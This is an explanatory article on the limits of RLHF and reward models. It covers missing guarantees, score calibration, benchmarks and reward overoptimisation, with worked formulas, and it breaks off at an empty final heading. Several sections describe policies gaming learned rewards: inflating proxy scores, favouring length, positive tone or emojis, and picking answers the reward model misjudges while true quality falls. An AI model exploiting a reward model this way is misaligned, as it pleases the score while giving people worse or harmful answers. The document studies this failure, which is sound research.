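# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback and reward models: missing guarantees, weak assumptions and costly refitting

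## What do RLHF and reward models do, and what would a guarantee say?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for behaving well. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer to a prompt a single score meant to predict human approval. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and large developers still collect the human comparisons it relies on.

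RLHF thus replaces a person's opinion with a machine's score. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of this approach. RLHF methods typically come with no guarantee that machine scores agree with human ones. Where such guarantees exist, they often rest on assumptions that are hard to defend. Many RLHF methods also require refitting, which means training large models again and takes a lot of computation. The paper makes these criticisms in one paragraph of its introduction, before presenting its own method, which sets a cut-off on a finished model's outputs without changing the model. The researchers therefore had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the alternatives, though their wording ("typically", "often" and "many") leaves room for exceptions. How far the criticisms hold depends on the details of the RLHF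 method, which are easiest to follow on a single prompt.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its example from PRISM, a public collection of people's reactions to chatbots. Someone asked two models who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that politics can change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

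Before anyone can collect such comparisons, the language model has to be able to answer questions. After its first training on web text, a model only continues the text it is given. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about an Arizona senator and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers to sample questions. The result usually serves as the reference model, the starting point for the later steps.

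Good sample answers take a lot of work to write, and for qualities such as tact or tone there is no single right answer to copy. Comparing two answers is much easier, so developers generate several answers to each prompt, show people two at a time, and record which one each person prefers.

Next comes the reward model. Engineers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer and $r(x,y)$ for the number. To connect these numbers with people's choices, engineers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 is

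$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this with chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

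Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. (These numbers, like those below, are only for illustration.) The gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers Ramaphosa is 82%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In practice that means minimising the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{w}) - r(x_i,y_i^{l})\big),$$

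where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $y_i^{w}$ is the answer that the person preferred in comparison $i$, and $y_i^{l}$ is the one the person passed over. The South African comparison adds $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20, to the sum. Had the person chosen Zuma, the same two scores would have added 1.70, and training would have raised the Zuma score and lowered the other. Christiano and colleagues did not trust the bare formula even in 2017. They built in a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people go on making mistakes however large the gap between the options.

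In the last step the reward model stands in for the person. The language model being trained, now called the policy and written $\pi$, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, errors included. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

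$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken over prompts and over the policy's own answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

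It is zero when the policy and the reference model give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model seldom gave. The KL weight $\tau$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$, divided by $Z(x)$. The divisor $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

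Say the reference model names Zuma 60% of the time and Ramaphosa 40%. With $\tau = 1$, Ramaphosa gets $0.4 \times e^{2} \approx 2.96$ and Zuma gets $0.6 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.99$. Dividing each by their sum gives Ramaphosa a probability of 75%, at a KL divergence of 0.25. Halving $\tau$ raises that probability to 93%, at a KL divergence of 0.64. The best policy at $\tau = 1$ still gives the wrong name a quarter of the time. A policy that always named Ramaphosa would incur a KL penalty of 0.92 and score 1.08 on the full objective, against 1.37 for the mixed policy. More training would not remove the wrong answers, because they come from the KL penalty.

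If the two scores were swapped, so that the reward model wrongly gave Zuma 2.0, the same formula with $\tau = 1$ would make the policy answer "Zuma" 87% of the time. The training run would still look normal, because the objective contains only the learned score. People's judgements affect the policy only through that score, and Chen and colleagues' complaint about missing guarantees is about the possible gap between the score and those judgements.

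The complaint about refitting follows from the same formula. The best policy depends on $r$, so anyone who corrects the scores needs a new policy to match. Nobody can calculate it directly, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible text. Developers approximate it with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps and needs fresh answers and fresh scores at each one. Liu and colleagues list this expense among PPO's main limitations. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method, rearranges the formula so that developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

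### From Atari games to one stage among eight

Christiano and colleagues developed their version of the method for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second video clips and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the game or simulator. With about an hour of human time, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to capture in a hand-written reward function. Contractors kept comparing clips while the robot trained, and the researchers found that this stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In the standard pipeline for language models, developers instead fit the reward model first and then train against it.

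Researchers at OpenAI had applied the method to language models by 2019. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. Others copied their recipe. Lambert reports that they used roughly 10,000 examples for the supervised stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. On their test set, labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, give or take 3 points.

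RLHF no longer dominates training after pretraining. Lambert describes it as one part among several, used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Much of the newer work is on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code runs. Some recent recipes also train several specialist models and then distil them into one.

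In *Rufus-Air*, a recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model in eight stages, with RLHF last. They ordered the stages largely by how easily a model could game the reward. They considered the learned preference score the main danger, so they trained against it only briefly. They collected no human judgements of their own, and an existing open reward model did all the scoring, on 75,815 prompts from a public dataset. Any human feedback that shaped the policy at this stage therefore came indirectly, from other people's comparisons of other models' answers.

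The largest companies disclose less. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026), in a July summary of Gemini's training data, lists human-preference data among the material for the later training stages. These statements show that human comparisons still feed into leading models, but not that either company uses the classic pipeline, since a company can use preference data to fit a reward model, to train the policy directly or just to test it.

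### What goes into a guarantee

A guarantee here means a proved bound, and it has four parts: the quantity it bounds, the population of prompts it covers, the confidence with which it holds, and the assumptions behind the proof. Chen and colleagues' target is a convenient specimen:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

$\mathcal D$ is a set of prompts with answers that people have rated for harm, and $\hat\lambda$ is a cut-off chosen from those ratings. $R$ is the risk, some summary of how badly people would rate the answers that pass the cut-off. The developer picks the ceiling $\alpha$ on $R$ and the allowed chance of failure $\delta$. For example, if people rate toxicity from 0 to 1 and the developer sets $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee might be that, with 95% confidence, the average human toxicity rating in the worst tenth of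 cases is at most 0.2.

Each part of the guarantee restricts what the developer can promise. The guarantee covers only the population that supplied the rated prompts, so it no longer applies if a company collects ratings on customer-service questions and then opens the system to teenagers in distress. The 95% confidence level means that if the company repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh prompts, at most about one repetition in twenty would produce a cut-off that exceeded the ceiling. It does not mean that 95% of answers are acceptable.

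Chen and colleagues need no assumptions about the language model or the scoring model. They assume that the prompts are drawn independently from one distribution and that ratings stay within fixed limits, and they treat the human rating as the truth. The theorem for their main procedure holds in the limit, as the number of rated prompts grows to infinity.

Chen and colleagues point out that a model can meet any risk ceiling by declining every prompt, so a valid bound on harm is of little use unless we also know how often the model answers.

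A benchmark result is a measurement on particular prompts with particular judges. The InstructGPT figure comes fairly close to a guarantee, because people did the judging and the figure has a margin of error. If future prompts and judges resemble those in the test, the figure also applies to new cases. But it measures how often people preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's, and a preferred answer can still be false or harmful.

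The Rufus-Air results are less direct evidence of human approval. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended questions, the RLHF stage raised the model's win rate against an old version of GPT-4 from 83% to 89%, and on creative writing from 39% to 53%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the judge. The model improved by that judge's standards, but a claim about human approval would also require knowing how often Claude Sonnet 4 and people agree on answers like these.

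### Three different things to guarantee

Chen and colleagues complain that there is no guarantee that machine scores agree with human scores. Such a guarantee could bound how often the reward model and a person pick different answers from a pair. The bound would hold for a stated source of answers. The source matters because reinforcement learning changes which answers the policy gives, and a reward model that agrees with people on the reference model's answers may not agree with them on the trained policy's answers.

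Someone choosing a chatbot might care more about average quality. For example, they might want people to rate the trained policy's answers higher on average than the reference model's, or nearly as high as those of the best available policy. Good agreement helps but doesn't guarantee this, because a policy can learn to favour the answers that the reward model misjudges. Good agreement isn't strictly necessary either, because a policy held very close to a good reference model stays good on average even if the scores are inaccurate, since they have hardly changed it.

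A company worried about abuse or dangerous advice cares most about rare bad answers, which an average can hide. Suppose two policies each give 1,000 answers, and people rate each answer's harm from 0 to 1. Policy A gives 990 harmless answers and 10 rated 1. Policy B gives 1,000 answers rated 0.01. Both average 0.01. A common way to tell them apart is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst share of cases. For the worst tenth, CVaR is 0.1 for policy A and 0.01 for policy B. The 90th percentile would reverse the ranking, since policy A scores 0 there and policy B scores 0.01. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR to percentiles because a percentile doesn't measure how bad the harm gets beyond it.

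A bound on average harm limits the worst cases only loosely. If harm is never negative, the worst tenth of cases can average at most ten times the overall mean, and the worst thousandth at most a thousand times, so the bound barely limits the harm from rare disasters.

A bound on the worst cases does not require accurate machine scores. Chen and colleagues' theorem holds even if machine ratings are "arbitrarily misaligned with human ratings", because the developer sets the cut-off using human ratings of the answers that pass it. The standard RLHF objective has no such human check. It maximises the average machine score minus the KL penalty.

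## What does a reward model's score mean?

A single score from a reward model has no fixed meaning. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer the same 73% chance of being preferred as scores of 102 and 101. Liu and colleagues say, in statistical terms, that comparisons identify differences in reward but not the rewards themselves.

The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, because people compare answers to the same prompt. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and define $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

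$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so $r'$ fits every comparison exactly as well as $r$ does. Suppose a developer blocks all answers that score below 0.85. An answer to a cooking question scores 0.9 and passes, while an answer to a medical question scores 0.6 and doesn't. Now subtract 1 from the score of every answer to the cooking question, and add 1 to the score of every answer to the medical question. The cooking answer drops to −0.1 and the medical answer rises to 1.6. Both decisions flip, yet the model still makes the same prediction about every comparison.

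In practice one network scores all prompts, so the shifts aren't arbitrary and a single cut-off may work acceptably, but the comparisons don't guarantee that it will. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists the lack of a trusted threshold for accepting an answer among its main criticisms of Bradley–Terry reward models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration step before using such scores as a safety filter.

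Policy training doesn't need the scores to have a fixed zero. In the formula for the best policy, adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies both every answer's weight and the divisor $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\tau}$, so the change cancels out. But the scale of the scores matters, because multiplying them all by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL weight $\tau$ by ten.

Even the differences between scores can mislead when people's preferences depend on something the reward model doesn't observe. Suppose an answer is slightly better than its rival for 60% of people and disastrous for the other 40%. It wins most comparisons and gets the higher score, although its average value is lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in such cases the scores rank answers by their average chance of winning rather than by their expected value, and *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome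 Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) builds on this proof.

### Ranking, calibration and rare harm

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Calibration is about the predicted probabilities. Among all the pairs where the model predicts a 73% chance, people should choose the favoured answer 73% of the time. A common measure, which *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out, is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

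$$\mathrm{ECE} \approx \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed share}_m-\text{predicted share}_m\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$.

A model can rank well and still have badly calibrated probabilities. Multiplying all its scores by ten leaves every ranking the same but changes a predicted 73% to 99.995%. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the language model Gemma-2-9B to judge paired answers, then applied temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs behind the probabilities by one fitted constant. The judge's agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%, but its calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.083. Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking either. If the answers come in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but can't rank the answers.

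Neither accuracy nor calibration protects against rare harm. Suppose a reward model gives one answer a 99% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs, and is right 990 times. Its accuracy is 99% and its calibration is perfect, but its ten errors could be in the only ten pairs where one answer gives dangerous advice. Testing the dangerous cases separately takes many examples. Even if the model got ten out of ten right, its error rate on such cases could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

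### Disagreement on the training data

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), an AAAI conference paper, compared a reward model's scores with the human choices in its own training data. It used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and two small reward models (435 million parameters each) from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One model was trained on three other datasets, and the other on those three plus the Anthropic pairs. Training on the Anthropic pairs raised agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%.

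In the remaining 26% of pairs, the trained model still scored the human-rejected answer higher, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". This figure covers all pairs in the paper's results, although the abstract's wording suggests that it covers only part of the dataset. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model scored the human-preferred answer higher, but the model with extra training did not.

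To look for causes, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer on 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. In 73% of pairs, its labels showed no difference on those two features. In the rest, its labels agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models also agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when neither did. Some of the "resistance" may therefore come from odd or careless human choices.

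Chance alone could also produce much of this disagreement. If people split 73 to 27 on every pair, a reward model that predicted this split exactly would match a single recorded choice only 73% of the time. The 26% figure shows that scores and recorded choices often differ, but it doesn't measure how often the score is wrong.

The researchers also tested whether tone alone could change which answer the reward model scored higher. They had Mistral 7B reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and focused on answers whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.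 (The paper's text gives the 12% for preferred answers, but its notation refers to rejected ones.) These effects are small, but a policy can easily learn to sound more positive during training.

### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks for reward models mostly report ranking accuracy. There are many of them: *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper from October, used eight.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the eight, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall. It scored 96.7% on safety, or about 15 errors on 450 prompts, but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

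*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether style outweighs content in a reward model's scores. In its hard pairs, the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is longer or better formatted. Among the models listed in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gets 88.9% on easy pairs and 42.1% on hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gets 91.9% and 70.1%.

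General-purpose language models can also act as reward models, by writing out their reasons and then choosing an answer. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested many of them in February. These are some of their accuracy figures, in per cent:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, in pairs | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 92.6 | 64.7 |
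| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 90.1 | 69.8 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |

The companies behind the first four judges have since released newer models. The RewardBench 2 column isn't comparable with the 84.1% above, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. Of the three benchmarks, PPE-Preference comes closest to measuring everyday human approval. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as a set of 16,038 preference pairs that tests agreement with real human preferences. No judge in the table reaches 70% on it, and Gemini 3 Pro does worse than its predecessor. Some of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the human choices, as with the Anthropic pairs.

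### From benchmark to trained policy

How well these scores predict results depends on how developers use the reward model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tests was 0.87.

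Scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The same researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same initial policy with PPO. Very low scores went with poor results, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because their base model was different from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

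Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each of the last two judges in the table, whose scores are nearly identical. The machine score rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests. The performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the comforting reply, but because it uses bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the match, so these percentages depend on its judgments. Two judges are enough to show that benchmark accuracy can fail as a predictor, but too few to show how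 often it does.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a better score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model improved results mainly by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two rival benchmarks.

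### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this gap. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Each step pushes up the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average, and pushes harder the further above it they score. If all the answers the policy is likely to give score nearly the same, the policy hardly changes.

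Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and the third is the best and the first the worst. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which gets one of the three pairs wrong. The less accurate model still moves the policy away from the worst answer much faster. Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the reward variance,

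$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the policy. In the example it is about 0.00007 for the first reward model and 0.13 for the second.

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both true quality and the reward model's score. They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost wholly inaccurate one that makes it fast. The second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Both proofs assume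 exact gradients, which real training only estimates.

Experiments with ordinary language models supported the theory. Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B against six reward models, after putting all their scores on a common scale. Five were trained on different mixtures of data. They ranked the policy's own answers correctly 59% to 66% of the time, and their reward variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made the sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. It had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and it raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one of the five trained reward models worked better than the true scores.

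After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, partly because of the artificial sixth model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because training against an inaccurate reward model eventually stops improving true quality and may reduce it.

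These experiments measured "true quality" with another reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human ratings, because human evaluation is expensive. The results are about how fast training works, and they give no reason to trust a score with high variance. In another experiment, with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. The best of the four also changed with the policy, so no single leaderboard could have identified it for every policy. Best-of-N sampling avoids the variance problem because it only needs the best answer to rank first, which may be why benchmarks predict its results better.

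### Attempts to give scores a scale

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tie scores to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, and a lead of 100 points implies a win rate of 64%. Zhu and colleagues noticed that reward models overrate some chatbots, notably Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. They generated its answers to 20,000 prompts, along with GPT-4o-mini's, and looked for one offset $\Delta$ that would make the average predicted win rate match the rate from the Elo ratings:

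$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^{O}+\Delta-s_i^{R}\big)\approx P_{\text{Elo}}.$$

Here $s_i^{O}$ is the score of the overrated chatbot's answer to prompt $i$, and $s_i^{R}$ is the score of the reference chatbot's answer. The researchers used the shifted scores to relabel the winner of each pair, then trained the reward model further on the new labels.

The correction produced modest gains. Of five reward models, the most improved went from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench, and one fell from 66.3% to 66.0%. A language model trained with corrected scores followed 74.5% of the instructions in a standard test, compared with 72.3% for one trained with uncorrected scores. The correction also changed which styles the reward model scored highly. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning answers as in losing ones before the correction and 0.6 times as often after it, but Zhu and colleagues do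 not show that people dislike emojis that much.

CHARM matches the average win rate between two chatbots, so a reward model can predict the correct 64% and still pick the wrong winner in many individual pairs. CHARM also applies the same offset to all topics, though the mismatch was almost three times as large for factual questions as for mathematics and reasoning. The scores still have no fixed zero, because adding $c(x)$ to both answers' scores leaves the equation unchanged.

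Li and colleagues calibrate probabilities instead. They train a language model to judge two answers and state the share of people who would prefer the second. Each training example needs only one person's choice, $y$, which is 1 for the second answer and 0 for the first. If the judge states the probability $p$, it earns a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$. When the true share is $q$, the average reward is

$$1-(p-q)^2-q(1-q),$$

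which is highest when $p=q$. In the long run the judge therefore does best by stating the true share.

On Gemma-2-9B, this training raised agreement with the majority label from 80.7% to 87.1% and cut the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.088. Temperature scaling, which doesn't change the model's parameters, reached a slightly lower error of 0.083. The choices used in this training came from simulated people, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. Li and colleagues also tested the trained judge on 1,000 comparisons by real people, where it matched the majority of three annotators 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. That test measured ranking accuracy, so it doesn't show that the judge's probabilities are calibrated to real people. Even a perfectly calibrated preference between two answers would not show whether either is acceptable.

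To make scores comparable across prompts, someone has to rate answers one at a time. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each answer a probability for every grade on a fixed scale, and part of its training data labels individual answers as good, normal or bad. These labels keep scores from shifting freely between prompts, because a bad answer moved into the "good" range would no longer fit the data. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 68.5% to 68.9%. Those benchmarks measure ranking, so a developer who wants to use the "good" range as a filter still needs human ratings to find out how often people would object to the answers in it.

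## Why can a higher score come with worse answers?

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores 995 of them correctly, all at 0.9 or below. The other five are harmful and should score 0, but the reward model gives them 1. Its average error is only 0.005, yet choosing the answer with the highest score always produces a harmful one.

Searching through more answers makes this more likely, even with the same reward model, because the search is more likely to include one of the reward model's mistakes. Say a language model gives one of these harmful answers 0.5% of the time. Best-of-N sampling then selects a harmful answer whenever the N answers include at least one. The chance of that is 7.7% with 16 answers, 39% with 100 and over 99% with 1,000.

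Training a policy is also a search for high-scoring answers. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\tau$ is the KL weight. Suppose harmless answers all score 0.5 and harmful ones score 1. At $\tau=1$, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.5% to only 0.8%, but it reaches 43% at $\tau=0.1$ and 99% at $\tau=0.05$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the true quality lost by training on an imperfect score. The formula includes the score's error as $e^{\text{error}/\tau}$, so the error's influence grows exponentially as the KL weight shrinks.

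They also point out that Bradley–Terry training does little to keep such errors small. Once the preferred answer leads by 5 points, the loss on that comparison is only 0.007, so a lead of 10 fits the data barely better than a lead of 5. But at $\tau=1$, the extra 5 points multiply the answer's probability relative to its rival's by another 148.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Overoptimisation means training against a reward model past the point where true quality begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality with human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer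 with the higher gold score. On these labels they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the results well:

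$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Here $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ describes how strongly overoptimisation then lowers the score. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

With invented coefficients $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the best-of-N formula gives a gold score of 0.8 at $d=1$. The score peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, falls back to 0.8 by $d=4$ and reaches zero at $d=5$, which is no better than before optimisation. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is about $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so the peak comes at roughly 1,400 answers per prompt. Reaching $d=5$ would take about 200 billion, so nobody would get there by sampling. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

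Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls more gently after its peak, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice the distance for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of improvement or overoptimisation. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

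Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Making the policy larger didn't make overoptimisation worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to work out how much optimisation is worthwhile with a given number of comparisons. They also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation.

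The obvious weakness of these experiments is that they use a gold model in place of a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can differ from what people really want, for example when an answer only looks right, and that their set-up leaves this out. Real overoptimisation could therefore be worse than they measured. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of language models, so their errors may be related.

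The effect also appears when answers are checked against known correct answers instead of scored by another reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model generate multiple answers to each school maths problem in the GSM8K test, and a public reward model picked one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when there were 512 answers to choose from. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%.

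### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but when Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the policy settle sooner, with the same gold score as a run without a penalty stopped at the same distance.

On an invented curve that peaks at $d=2.5$, a penalty gives the best available result if it holds the policy near 2.5 and a worse one if it lets the policy drift to 4, but no penalty raises the curve itself. Gao and colleagues found that penalised policies reached higher proxy scores at a given distance but no better gold scores, so the penalty made the proxy score more misleading. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

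To use either a penalty or early stopping, developers have to know where answer quality peaks. They can't find that point from the proxy score, which keeps rising both before and after it.

### Why the curve turns down

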